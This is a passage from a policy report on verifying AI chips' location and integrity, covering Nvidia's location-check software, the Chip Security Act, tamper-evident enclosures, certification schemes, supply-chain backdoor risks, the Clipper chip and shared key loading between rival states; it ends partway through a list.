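Attestation is also unavailable for many important chips. Fleet Intelligence can monitor Nvidia's older Hopper GPUs, which include the H100 and H200, but it supports attestation only for Blackwell and newer generations. According to Nvidia's *RPM Installation*, attestation on those newer GPUs works only when the system is not in confidential-computing mode. A cloud company that uses this mode to protect its customers' data would have to prove its GPUs' identity another way.

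Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, about one in 200 of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide. The new requirement will raise that number, but it will not reach a shell company that never installs the agent or a university that buys servers through a reseller. Nvidia says it will also continue to visit customers after delivery to check that its products are still there.

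### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make some form of location check compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representative Bill Foster is a cosponsor in the House. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification", as far as practicable, of whether anyone had illegally diverted the chip.

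The requirement allows methods other than timed replies. According to Newsroom America, the mechanism could be a facility inspection, a company statement or a location signal that the GPU sends when it comes online. A company statement would add little to the present system. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that Cotton's original bill also required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

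Rehman, who admits to having no legal experience, notes that the committee's text calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't say they must be unannounced. A smuggler who knows when the inspectors are coming can borrow chips for the day. Rehman also thinks a year is too long to wait, but Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists methods that would each take about a year to introduce, so the deadline seems demanding but realistic.

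On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled his support for a group of chip bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). On 8 December the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill, which usually passes. The text includes the Chip Security Act and two other bills on exports of chips and chipmaking machines, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the controls within days. The text was due before the House Rules Committee on 9 December and would then need a final vote in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026).

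There has been disagreement about whether the technology is ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster told *MIT Technology Review* in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the opposite. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", though they put nothing in writing. Foster is not a neutral witness, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions. But his account became more plausible on 30 November, when Nvidia announced that customers can use its software to verify their products' location.

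The association's word "untested" still fairly describes a system that has to work against determined smugglers, but "infeasible" is harder to defend, at least for a check that only has to show that a chip in Singapore is not in China.

In May 2025, Reuters reported that Foster planned rules to track chips and stop them from starting up without a proper licence. The text that Rehman quotes requires verification but no means of disabling a chip. Foster now intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require an advanced GPU to have a verified operating licence before it can connect. The owner of a smuggled chip could then no longer keep it running just by ignoring the challenges.

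### An official visit and a registered address

People compare location verification to an *end-use check*, in which an official visits a foreign buyer to see whether exported goods are where they should be and are being used for their declared purpose. Both check a claim after the sale, but location verification relies on a signature sent to a landmark instead of an official seeing the machines.

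This makes it harder to fool the official with a stolen key. The official can also notice undeclared racks, and doesn't need to examine every chip. If 1% of a data centre's 20,000 chips are missing, checking 300 of the chips' places at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one gap.

A timed challenge is much easier to repeat than an inspection. The smuggler in Malaysia who installed 2,400 chips to satisfy inspectors, then shipped them to China, needed to pass only one inspection. Daily challenges from a nearby landmark would have shown within a day that the chips had stopped replying in time, unless the smuggler had copied their keys.

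Fleet Intelligence's compute zones are more like a registered address. Many countries require residents to tell an office where they live. The office usually believes them, and a false statement can lead to a fine. A timed reply gives a verifier better evidence than the address office has, but the penalty is less certain. A resident is normally in the same country as the office, whereas a smuggler may be beyond the reach of US courts. The United States can refuse to let a company buy more chips, but that is a small loss to a shell company created for a single purchase.

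### Is an imperfect check worth having?

Critics also object that knowing a chip's location is little help in identifying who uses it, and better engineering would not change that. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might run cloud services for an American company or train models for an intermediary with ties to China. A correct location reading would be the same in both cases.

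The Commerce Department has begun to deal with remote use separately, issuing rules in November 2026 meant to stop companies from avoiding the controls by using data centres in third countries. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. A location check could help enforce such a licence by showing that the chips stayed in the licensed country, but somebody would still have to find out who was renting them.

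Critics also doubt that anyone would follow up on the leads. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained. CSIS asks whether technical controls can substitute for institutions that enforce the law, and whether such controls would damage foreign buyers' trust in American technology. China has already accused Nvidia of building location tracking into its chips (Schneier 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*).

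Supporters compare the checks with the present situation rather than with a perfect system. The bill's sponsors concede that "no tool is foolproof" in a March 2026 letter on the website of Senator Tom Cotton's office. But Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS currently cannot tell where chips end up after export. A list on which one chip in three is smuggled would therefore be a large improvement, especially for an agency with few investigators, because they could stop choosing sites almost blindly.

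The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, says that companies would receive the location data and would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This would protect customers from continuous government surveillance, but companies that profit from the sales would decide whether to report. CSET's proposal for an independent operator would reduce this conflict of interest.

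The case for the checks is strongest for future exports. A firmware update could add timed replies to some chips already in use, but the people holding the 450,000 smuggled chips will not install it. IAPS sees a possible benefit for honest buyers, because governments that could check individual chips would have less need to restrict whole countries. International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed its screening now faced an extra, time-consuming layer of compliance. The company did not yet know whether the new licensing rules would slow its business, but was willing to adopt Fleet Intelligence if that would help those customers get approval.

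## How far can the devices resist an owner who has them in hand?

A smuggler who extracts the signing key from a chip can use a laptop to pass the chip's location check, and the same theft would defeat most remote attestation. How much a verifier can rely on these devices therefore depends on how hard they are to break into and whether anyone would notice a break-in. The owner of an AI chip is well placed to try, with a private building, months of time and thousands of identical chips to practise on.

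### Stickers, resin and self-destruction

A tamper-evident device shows that somebody has opened it. A simple example is a sticker across the seam of a server case that tears when someone peels it off. O'Gara and colleagues require that an inspector can notice the damage quickly and cheaply, so a seal that takes a laboratory a week to examine hardly qualifies. The sticker doesn't prevent anyone from opening the case, and it helps only if an inspector checks it.

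O'Gara and colleagues call a device tamper-resistant when opening it costs more than some, but not all, attackers can spend. They reserve "tamper-proof" for devices that no relevant attacker could afford to open. For example, a manufacturer can make a device more expensive to open by casting its circuit board in hard resin, which an attacker has to grind away without tearing the wires inside.

A tamper-responding device acts when its sensors detect an attack. IBM's *4770 Data Sheet* describes an HSM on a plug-in card that destroys its secrets and becomes permanently inoperable if someone penetrates the module or manipulates its power or temperature. This protection is active from the time of manufacture, so the sensors also need power during storage and shipping. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that AI chips could be shipped with an unbroken power supply, much as some goods are kept refrigerated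 throughout transport.

### What a certificate tests

Evidence that a device resists tampering usually comes from two certification schemes. FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for hardware and software that handle cryptographic keys. The standard, published as NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), covers physical security as well as areas such as user roles, software and self-tests. It has four levels, and the international standard it is based on (ISO, 2020) is designed for settings that range from a guarded facility to a completely unprotected location. The testing laboratory atsec (2019) summarises the physical requirements roughly as follows.

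| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade components |
| 2 | An opaque cover and tamper evidence |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or coating, and a response if someone opens a cover or door |
| 4 | An envelope that detects penetration and responds, plus protection against abnormal conditions and deliberately induced faults |

Few products reach Level 4, the top level. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four, sold by IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no publicly reported break of these devices, but thought it unclear how well they would resist a state. One attack did break an older IBM model by misusing its software commands, without tampering with the casing.

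Certification is also time-limited. NIST's *Certificate #4558* rates a version of the IBM 4770 at Level 4 under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, with an end date of 21 September 2026. After that date, NIST lets US agencies keep such modules only in existing systems. The card's strength doesn't change on that date, but buyers of new equipment need evidence that it meets newer requirements.

Common Criteria, an international scheme, measures how much effort an attack takes. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, tells evaluators how to score that effort. They give points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access to samples and equipment that an attack needs, first for working it out and again for repeating it on another device. An attack that takes two months to develop and three days to repeat scores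 5 + 4 = 9 points for time alone. The lowest-scoring successful attack determines the device's rating. According to GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry standards body, a total of 15 or less earns no rating, 25 to 30 counts as "moderate", and 31 or more as "high".

If the attacker extracts a master key that all the devices share, repeating the attack scores nothing, because the attacker already has everything.

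A high rating is good evidence that a device can resist criminals, but much weaker evidence that it can resist a state, because the tests are short. ENISA expects about three person-months of testing for a new chip, and says an evaluator is unlikely to spend more than three months attacking it. A state that put 100 people on the problem for three years would spend 3,600 person-months, or 1,200 times as much. The scoring also covers only the effort to break the first device and the next one, whereas a verifier of AI chips would want to know the effort needed to break the ten-thousandth. Neither scheme considers whether anyone will inspect the building after an attack.

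ENISA's examples show how much the value of an attack depends on the surrounding system. If a card holds only its own key, and the bank cancels that key within days of hearing that the card is lost, an attack that takes a week is pointless. If the card holds a key for the whole system, an attack that takes a year may still be worthwhile. Even if an AI chip holds only its own key, that key could stay valid for years, because an owner who has copied it will not report it.

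### Who is attacking?

Ansari grades attackers by their resources, while CNAS grades them by how much they spend and how much they mind being caught, and a verifier needs to know all three.

A company that is cutting corners cares a great deal about not getting caught. It will probably look for a firmware bug or an ambiguous rule, which it can later explain as a mistake. It also has to limit how many people know, in case an employee talks, although Petrie and Aarne point out that dozens of Volkswagen employees took part in the modifications that let its cars pass emissions tests. Ansari thinks that signed firmware and properly enforced secure boot can in principle handle most attacks of this kind.

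A well-funded smuggling group can also buy laboratory equipment and attack selected chips physically. It has little reason to worry about a torn seal, because it does not expect an inspection.

A state has semiconductor laboratories that can examine and alter individual circuits. Petrie and Aarne imagine hundreds of specialists in a secret operation, or thousands if the state has openly abandoned an agreement. Ansari's main reassurance is that this laboratory work does not scale. If each laboratory needed three days per chip, 50 laboratories would need more than three years to get through 20,000 chips.

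That argument is sound as long as every chip needs its own laboratory work. It fails if work on the first few chips reveals a flaw that software can exploit on all the others. The number of chips an attacker needs also varies enormously. Petrie and Aarne note that stealing a model's weights may take a single compromised device, whereas escaping a licensing scheme could take thousands or millions. Meanwhile the tools are getting cheaper, according to O'Gara and colleagues, who mention electron microscopes and the ion beams that can edit a finished chip. (A state might also get a weakness into the design before the factory makes the chip, which no enclosure would prevent.)

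Products differ, so the placements below are approximate.

| Device | Place on the certification scales | Attacker its designers had in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Secure element | The best smartcard chips aim for "high" under Common Criteria | A well-funded criminal group |
| PUF inside a chip | No separate rating; evaluators rate the whole chip | A well-funded group that searches a switched-off chip for keys |
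| HSM | Often FIPS Level 3, occasionally Level 4 | A well-funded group; at Level 4, perhaps some states |
| TEE on a server processor | Physical attack is out of scope, so physically close to Level 1 | A dishonest operator who attacks through software, such as a company cutting corners |
| Security coprocessor | Varies; a separate TPM can undergo tests like a smartcard's, but a controller inside a GPU relies on the GPU's package | Mostly software attackers; the unbuilt guarantee processor is meant to face states |

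The gap is widest for the AI chip itself. Ansari cites a RAND report's finding that the H100's security features serve cloud companies with many customers and do not protect the GPU's operation from physical attack. O'Gara and colleagues want researchers to retest existing components before anyone relies on them for governance, because guarding a treaty makes a component a far more attractive target than guarding a customer's data does.

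### A promise the chipmakers never made

In 2025, researchers with physical access to fully updated server processors used inexpensive equipment to obtain their attestation keys. SecurityWeek reported that the attack affects the latest TEEs from Intel and AMD and the attestation of Nvidia GPUs, which relies on those TEEs.

An owner who holds a machine's attestation key can forge reports of software that the machine never ran, so attestation from a machine in the owner's building is weak evidence unless something else protects the machine.

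Neither chipmaker regards this as a defect. AMD (2025) plans no fix, because physical attacks fall outside the scope of its technology. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel likewise keeps its earlier exclusion of such attacks. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

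Schneier is right about what many users need, but the companies had already said publicly that they exclude physical attacks. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* describes modern TEEs as protecting data even from attackers with full control of a system's software, which is a narrower promise than protection from someone who can tamper with the hardware. A company can still respond to attacks it excludes, as AMD did when it released mitigations for a different flaw, reported by academics, that also required physical access, according to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

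In separate guidance, Intel (2025) advises those who rely on attestation to find out how well the machine is physically protected, and says platform owners can prove which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold. This advice suits a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company, whose guards have no reason to help an attacker, but in a rival state's data centre the guards work for the party under suspicion. A domestic regulator can probably use TEEs in the data centres of an independent cloud company, because a secret attack there would need that company's help. Between rival states, physical protection has to come from an enclosure or an inspector.

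### Building a better box

Chipmakers do not normally supply that enclosure. AMD's *Physical Security* leaves coatings and enclosures for its programmable chips to the company that builds the finished system.

One promising design turns the enclosure itself into a PUF. Its walls contain a conductive mesh whose electrical properties vary randomly from one enclosure to the next. O'Gara and colleagues describe how it would work:

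1. When the power comes on, a circuit measures the mesh and derives a key from it.
2. The device uses this key to decrypt the secrets it needs.
3. While the device runs, the same circuit watches the mesh. If the readings change, it erases the key and everything it decrypted.
4. If somebody drilled through the wall while the power was off, the mesh gives a different reading at the next start, and the device cannot derive its key.

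The enclosure needs no battery, because damage done while the power is off can still be detected when the power returns. An ordinary SRAM PUF lacks this protection, since a hole in the box does not affect the memory cells inside the chip.

Petrie and Aarne see two difficulties. Deriving the key may take seconds, but some attacks require a response within milliseconds, so the active monitoring in step 3 is essential. The key must also protect something the chip cannot run without, so that losing the key makes the chip useless. Firmware is an obvious candidate, but if every chip uses the same firmware, one employee who leaked a copy could unlock them all. Calibration values unique to each chip would be safer.

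The flexHEG enclosure could combine such a mesh with sensors for light, radiation, temperature and voltage. Petrie and Aarne suggest letting several sensors trigger the response independently, so that an attacker cannot succeed by disabling one. Erasing the keys and data is enough to protect secrets but not to enforce a rule about future use, because the owner would still have a working chip and might find other firmware for it.

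In that case the enclosure has to disable the chip permanently. A charged capacitor could send a destructive surge through the chip, and engineers could add this to existing designs. The chipmaker could instead scatter thousands of *antifuses* across the chip. An antifuse is a connection that starts open and closes permanently when a high voltage is applied. Antifuses are harder to work around, but they have to be built into the chip from the start. Even so, Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and they find the cost per device hard to estimate.

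Other measures limit what a successful attacker gains. If each chip has its own key, an owner who steals one key can impersonate only that chip. Sharing keys for speed weakens this protection. In Petrie and Aarne's network design, a flexHEG device encrypts its traffic to all its partners with one temporary key, so an attacker who breaks one device also gets the temporary keys of every device that sends data to it. They propose that each sender occasionally sign a hash of its past messages with its private key, which would expose forgeries.

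Components can also check each other's identities and stop working if someone combines them differently. O'Gara and colleagues recommend this partly because of reports in 2023 that assembly lines were converting consumer graphics cards for use in data centres.

Cameras and seals are much simpler, and data centres already have the cameras. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that experts have reportedly defeated some older seals, but they doubt that an owner could do this unnoticed to a large share of a data centre's chips. Surprise visits help because the owner has no time to replace broken seals or swap in untouched machines. Ansari cites an assessment that found no technological obstacle to regular data-centre inspections, though they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

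### Heat, repairs and false alarms

Most research on secure enclosures concerns smartcards and other small, low-power devices. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which the enclosure must let out while still blocking physical access. Petrie and Aarne consider putting the barrier between the chip and its cooling plate, where it would have to be very thin and conduct heat very well. If the barrier also surrounds the cooling plate, air could flow through a metal foam that blocks any straight path to the chip. With liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside.

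A larger enclosure is easier to design because it does not have to fit a particular chip. It could enclose a server tray, a rack or even the whole building. But one breach exposes every chip inside, and a single failed part may force somebody to open the enclosure.

Hardware failures are common. During Meta's training of Llama 3, confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. If 5% of GPUs fail each year, a sealed rack of 72 would have only about a 2.5% chance of getting through a year without a failure. With eight spare GPUs inside, it would have a 99% chance of having enough working GPUs at the end of the year, but after three years it would have lost about ten. Petrie and Aarne expect spares to work well in Nvidia's racks, where central switches connect the GPUs, and less well in Google's grids of chips, where traffic has to be rerouted around a failed chip.

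False alarms are probably the strongest practical objection to self-destruction. If each of 20,000 enclosures raised a false alarm once every ten years on average, the data centre would have 2,000 a year, or between five and six a day. If each false alarm destroyed a $30,000 chip, the owner would lose $60 million a year. A false alarm from a tamper-evident seal does much less harm because it only takes up an inspector's time, but inspectors who see several a day may start to check broken seals less carefully.

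An enclosure could instead erase its keys and wait for an inspector to restore them. A false alarm would then do less damage, but an attacker would be left with an intact chip. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that developers would ordinarily accept extra costs of 1–2%, perhaps 5% to satisfy a regulation and 20% with strong support from top leadership. Losing a tenth of the chips every year would clearly be too much, so a self-destruct mechanism needs a far lower rate of false alarms than in this example.

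A tamper-evident enclosure is a more modest project. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing methods to data centres would take two to ten person-years, with deployment possible in one to three years.

### When is a broken seal enough?

Ansari concludes that governance hardware should aim for the kind of assurance the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) provides, rather than perfect tamper-proofing. Cheating should cost companies and smugglers more than complying, and an attack by a state should leave detectable evidence.

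A simple calculation supports this for large-scale cheating. If an owner has opened 100 of 20,000 enclosures and inspectors check 600 at random, they have about a 95% chance of picking at least one of the opened ones. Even if they overlook the damage half the time, they have a 78% chance of catching the owner. The seals do not have to be perfect, as long as the owner cannot keep opened machines away from the inspectors. Petrie and Aarne warn that an owner might report such machines as lost, so a verifier should treat an unexplained missing chip much like a broken seal.

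If the owner needs to open only one enclosure, the same inspection has a 3% chance of finding that enclosure. Tamper evidence is therefore a poor defence for a model's weights or a key that many devices share. Protecting those secrets requires a device that erases them when it detects tampering.

Inspectors also have to come in time. Nuclear inspectors plan visits around how long a state would need to turn diverted material into a weapon. For AI chips, the equivalent is the length of a forbidden training run. If an owner bypassed the controls on all 20,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second at 40% efficiency, a run of 10²⁵ operations would take about two weeks. Monthly inspections could easily come too late, and nobody can recall the weights once the owner has copied them. A hundred chips would need nearly eight years for the same run, so even yearly inspections would come well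 before it finished.

Finally, somebody has to act on what the inspectors find. Petrie and Aarne cite the Biological Weapons Convention as an agreement that made cheating less attractive without perfect verification. It is a poor example because the convention has no inspection system of its own, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme while a member. The IAEA is a better model, but as Ansari notes, it works with the consent of its member states and cannot shut down a facility remotely. A regulator can fine a company whose seals are broken, but when a state breaks its own seals, the other parties have to decide whether to impose sanctions, resume their own training runs or do nothing.

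Tamper evidence works worst against a state that openly leaves an agreement, because the state can quickly remove every seal and the other parties gain only a warning. Seals would also do little about smuggled chips, since inspectors don't know where to look for them. CNAS proposes working up to stronger protection in stages, starting with firmware updates that put an early operating licence on exported chips. Tamper-evident chips would follow in places that inspectors can occasionally visit, and chipmakers would then harden later generations further. CNAS also suggests a public prize for finding weaknesses in today's AI chips.

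## Why would a rival state trust the chip and its maker?

Even if no owner could break into an AI chip, a verifier would still depend on the people who made it. Anyone who controls the maker's signing keys can certify a device that doesn't exist, and anyone who designs or manufactures the chip can add a hidden function. A regulator can accept this if it trusts the chipmaker more than the data centre. It is a much bigger problem between the United States and China, because Nvidia has to obey American law and Huawei has to obey Chinese law.

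### Forged evidence and hidden functions

Suppose the United States and China agree to limit training runs, and American data centres use attestations from Nvidia chips to prove their compliance. If US officials got hold of a key that Nvidia uses to certify its devices, they could certify an ordinary computer as a genuine GPU and have it send Chinese inspectors validly signed reports that it was running approved software. As Gloria Z points out, the forger doesn't need a physical chip. A registry of public keys would expose a fake GPU that nobody had registered, but it wouldn't expose a computer that signed with a registered chip's private key, which somebody at the factory could have copied.

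China would also worry that Nvidia chips in its own data centres might have a hidden function that leaks data, stops the chip on command, or makes its random numbers predictable so that the maker could work out the chip's keys. The United States would have the same two worries about Huawei's chips. The two worries need different remedies, because signatures from other parties make evidence harder to forge but do not remove a hidden circuit.

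### Who could interfere, and when

An AI chip passes through many hands, and buyers have to trust somebody at every stage.

| Stage | Whom buyers have to trust | What a dishonest insider could do |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The chip company and its suppliers of design software and ready-made circuit blocks | Add a function to every chip |
| Fabrication | The foundry, such as TSMC, and whoever makes its masks (the stencils for printing circuits) | Alter all the chips or selected batches |
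| Packaging and shipping | Packaging firms, testers and carriers | Swap the chip or add a second one |
| Key loading | Whoever generates the keys and runs the certificate authorities | Keep copies of keys, or certify false devices |
| Firmware updates | Whoever holds the firmware-signing key | Change the chip's behaviour after an inspection |

A hidden circuit could be tiny. A compact signature checker can be built with 36,000 transistors, fewer than one for every two million on an H100. A designer could put such a circuit in every chip with little risk of anyone finding it by chance. A foundry that wanted to alter only the chips for one country would need a second set of masks and would have to keep the altered wafers separate.

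Firmware updates keep the chip's owner dependent on its maker for as long as the chip is in use. A chip may receive new firmware after it passes inspection, but an owner who refuses all updates is left with the known security holes.

The maker's staff may be entirely honest, but their government could still compel them to cooperate, perhaps in secret.

### The H20 dispute

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for Chinese customers, to stay within US export limits. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company to explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks" (a backdoor is a hidden way into a system), Fortune (2025) reported. According to Xinhua (2025), the regulator noted that US lawmakers wanted tracking functions in exported chips, and said American AI experts had disclosed that Nvidia's "tracking and positioning" and "remote shutdown"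 technologies had matured.

That accusation is vaguer than it first seems, because a technology can be mature without being in the H20. The English version that Schneier quoted makes a much stronger claim, that the experts had revealed that the chips "have location tracking" and can be shut down remotely.

The regulator's statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), named none of the experts and described no circuit, firmware or test result. Three months earlier, Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) had quoted Representative Bill Foster as saying that much of the tracking technology was already built into Nvidia's chips. Independent experts agreed with him. The regulator may have had this report in mind, though nothing public connects the two. In any case, a chip that could take part in a location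 check, given suitable software, does not necessarily report its location secretly.

Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips have no backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control. Its chief security officer, David Reber, repeated the denial in a blog post, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. The Communist Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, still asked how China could trust Nvidia and demanded "convincing security evidence", according to All About Industries (2025). An account linked to the state broadcaster called the H20 chip unsafe, citing a 1992 US surveillance initiative and a US bill from May 2025, according to Tech Edition (2025). These are reasons to suspect the US government's intentions, but they are not evidence of what is in the chip.

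The summons was not a penalty, and Geopolitechs puts the likely maximum fine at 500,000 yuan, a trivial sum for Nvidia. The greater danger was a formal security review. The American memory-chip maker Micron failed one in May 2023, less than two months after the review began, and some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove its chips. The regulator had not opened such a review of Nvidia when Geopolitechs wrote.

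After raising suspicions about the H20, the regulator asked whether Nvidia's new optional location software was also a backdoor, although Nvidia maintained that it could not switch off chips in the field (Tom's Hardware reports both positions). By May 2026, sales of the more powerful H200 to China had also stalled. TrendForce (2026), citing Reuters, reports security concerns on both sides, as well as Beijing's fear that large imports would hold back China's own chip industry. An outsider therefore can't tell how much of the distrust is about security.

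The public record does not support the claim of a hidden shutdown function. But the broader worry that Nvidia would follow American orders is correct, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has more or less confirmed it. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he told a Senate committee that the US government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is "to comply fully". He also promised to share information with the government to help stop smuggling.

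According to CSIS, the draft US bill on chip security prohibits features that could disable a chip "without due process". This safeguard would reassure an American buyer more than a Chinese one, since American officials and courts would decide what due process requires.

### The Clipper chip

The Chinese worry has an American precedent. In 1993 the US government introduced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls. Each chip had its own key, and two federal agencies each held half of a copy of that key. Officials with legal authority could combine the halves and listen to the calls, an arrangement called *key escrow*. The encryption algorithm was secret, so buyers also had to trust the government's assurance that it was secure.

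At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data from which officials could recover the key for that call. The receiving chip would not decrypt anything unless this block passed a check, but the check was only 16 bits long. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that a user could try random blocks until one passed, which takes about 2¹⁶, or 65,536, attempts. The user could then make encrypted calls that the officials could not read.

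NVIDIA cites the flaws in Clipper as a warning that backdoors help malicious parties, but Blaze's attack mainly hurt the officials, because it let people use the encryption without giving the government access. NVIDIA's argument that the access key itself undermined users' confidence is stronger. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but few people bought Clipper phones, and the government abandoned the plan within a few years. After the government declassified the algorithm in 1998, cryptographers found no practical way to break it, so sound encryption evidently wasn't enough for buyers who knew that somebody else had a key.

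Splitting the key between two agencies gave some protection against a rogue official but gave a foreign buyer almost none, since both agencies belonged to the same government. An operating licence for AI chips would have the same weakness if two US government departments held the signing keys.

### Publishing the design

A chipmaker could publish its design so that anyone can look for hidden functions. Gloria Z mentions three projects of this kind. OpenTitan is a design for a complete root-of-trust chip, Caliptra is a root of trust that chipmakers can build into their own processors, and the Czech company Tropic Square makes a secure element. Some open designs are already in commercial products such as Chromebooks. Gloria Z observes that components that mutually distrustful parties rely on tend to become public goods, as encryption algorithms did.

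In practice, a chip's design may be only partly open. bunniestudios describes Cramium, a start-up that planned to publish the logic of its chip's cryptographic circuits and one of its two processor cores. The foundry's confidentiality rules prevented it from publishing the exact shapes on the masks. The start-up also chose a closed commercial design for the circuit that connects the parts, because it wanted a proven one for a chip that would cost more than $20 million to bring to production.

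Chipmakers have reasons to keep designs secret. The firmware of a traditional secure element cannot be updated, so if someone found a flaw, a recall could cost the maker tens of millions of dollars. The maker gains little by helping people look for one. Secrecy can also delay an attacker, which matters for military equipment because a few weeks may decide a battle. But secrecy is a poor basis for a treaty, because a state has little reason to accept a rival's device that it is not allowed to examine.

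A published design still doesn't prove that the chip a buyer receives follows it. Design software translates the published logic into a layout of transistors, a foundry prints that layout, and other companies cut, package and ship the result. bunniestudios warns that somebody could substitute a different chip at any of these steps, most easily if the package is standard. The buyer also can't hash a chip like a file. The buyer can request a measurement from the chip, but a false chip could return the expected hash.

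Testers can compare the chip with its published design. They can feed random inputs to the real chip and to a simulation of the design, and look for differences. They can also run a circuit faster and faster until it fails. The design indicates which signal path should fail first, and an added circuit may change the result by slowing a path down.

Neither test can rule out a backdoor. If a hidden function responds to only one 128-bit input, a tester trying a billion inputs a second would need more than 10²¹ years on average to find it. The trigger could arrive in ordinary data, so disconnecting the chip from the internet might not block it.

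Publishing firmware works better, because people can compare files exactly. With public source code and a reproducible build, each state can check the reported hash for itself. But this assumes that the chip measures its firmware accurately. A compromised compiler could also insert the same backdoor into everybody's copy, and the hashes would still match. States can reduce that risk by building the compiler with a second, independent compiler.

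### Taking chips apart

A state might try to check a purchase of a thousand chips by examining a few, chosen at random, under a microscope. Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that they know of no way to do this for a leading AI chip without destroying it. An examiner would have to photograph a layer, strip it off and repeat this for dozens of layers with tens of billions of transistors, and the researchers are unsure whether even that would work. The examiner would also need the original design for comparison, which companies such as Nvidia guard as a trade secret.

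The buyer has to choose which chips to dissect, and only after delivery. If 5% of a shipment has been altered, dissecting 59 random chips gives a 95% chance of including an altered one. At $30,000 a chip, that would destroy about $1.8 million of hardware. If only one chip in 20,000 is altered, the chance of including one among the 59 falls to 0.3%.

Inspecting a sample of chips, like checking seals, works best against cheating that relies on many altered chips. Harack and colleagues warn that it offers little protection if a single altered chip can join a trusted group and read all the other chips' data. They also know of no way to prove that two chips are identical, so finding no alterations in the sample does not prove that the chips still in use are unaltered.

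Older and simpler chips are easier to check because laboratories can reliably image circuits with a single layer and much larger transistors. These chips are too slow to be practical for training a frontier model, but Harack and colleagues suggest that such chips could guard a fast, untrusted chip, much as flexHEG's guarantee processor would.

This seems the most promising answer to hidden functions in the GPU, because the rival states would have to agree on only a small, simple component. Price should not be the obstacle, since a $200 open chip would add less than 1% to the cost of a $30,000 GPU. The $200 figure comes from a discussion under the bunniestudios post, where the author imagines an open chip made with older technology competing against a $5 chip and expects almost everyone to buy the cheaper one.

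The guard's speed is a harder problem. bunniestudios considers the older processes too slow for post-quantum cryptography, which new security hardware increasingly needs. That might be acceptable for a guard that signs one report an hour, but not for one that has to authenticate all of a GPU's traffic. The guard also cannot make a GPU work after a hidden function shuts the GPU down.

Rivals could also build the sensitive components together, as American and Soviet teams did with equipment for nuclear verification. Harack and colleagues suggest opening the work to outsiders and paying large bounties for flaws, since two great powers might both miss something. But joint production of the most advanced chips would expose secrets of firms such as TSMC and Nvidia, and they expect intense resistance from the companies and their governments.

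### Several makers and a shared key

Gloria Z thinks a treaty probably cannot rely only on vendors from one country. A verifier could instead require two security devices, say an American and a Chinese one, to sign every report. If each device had a 10% chance of being compromised, and the two risks were independent, there would be a 1% chance that both were compromised.

The risks may not be independent, however. The same foundry might make both devices, or both designs might include the same licensed circuit. Requiring two signatures also lets either maker block the evidence by making its device fail. A second signature does not protect secrecy if both devices can read the data, because either could leak them. To prevent this, outgoing data would have to pass through both devices in turn, so that each could block the other's transmissions.

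States could also load a chip's key together, so that its maker never knows the whole key. Elliptic-curve keys make this fairly simple because they add up. The public key for a private number *x* is *x*·*G*, where *G* is a fixed point on the curve that everyone knows. States A and B could proceed like this:

1. The chip picks a secret number *r* and publishes *r*·*G*.
2. State A picks a secret number *a*, publishes *a*·*G*, and loads *a* into the chip with its own equipment. State B does the same with a number *b*.
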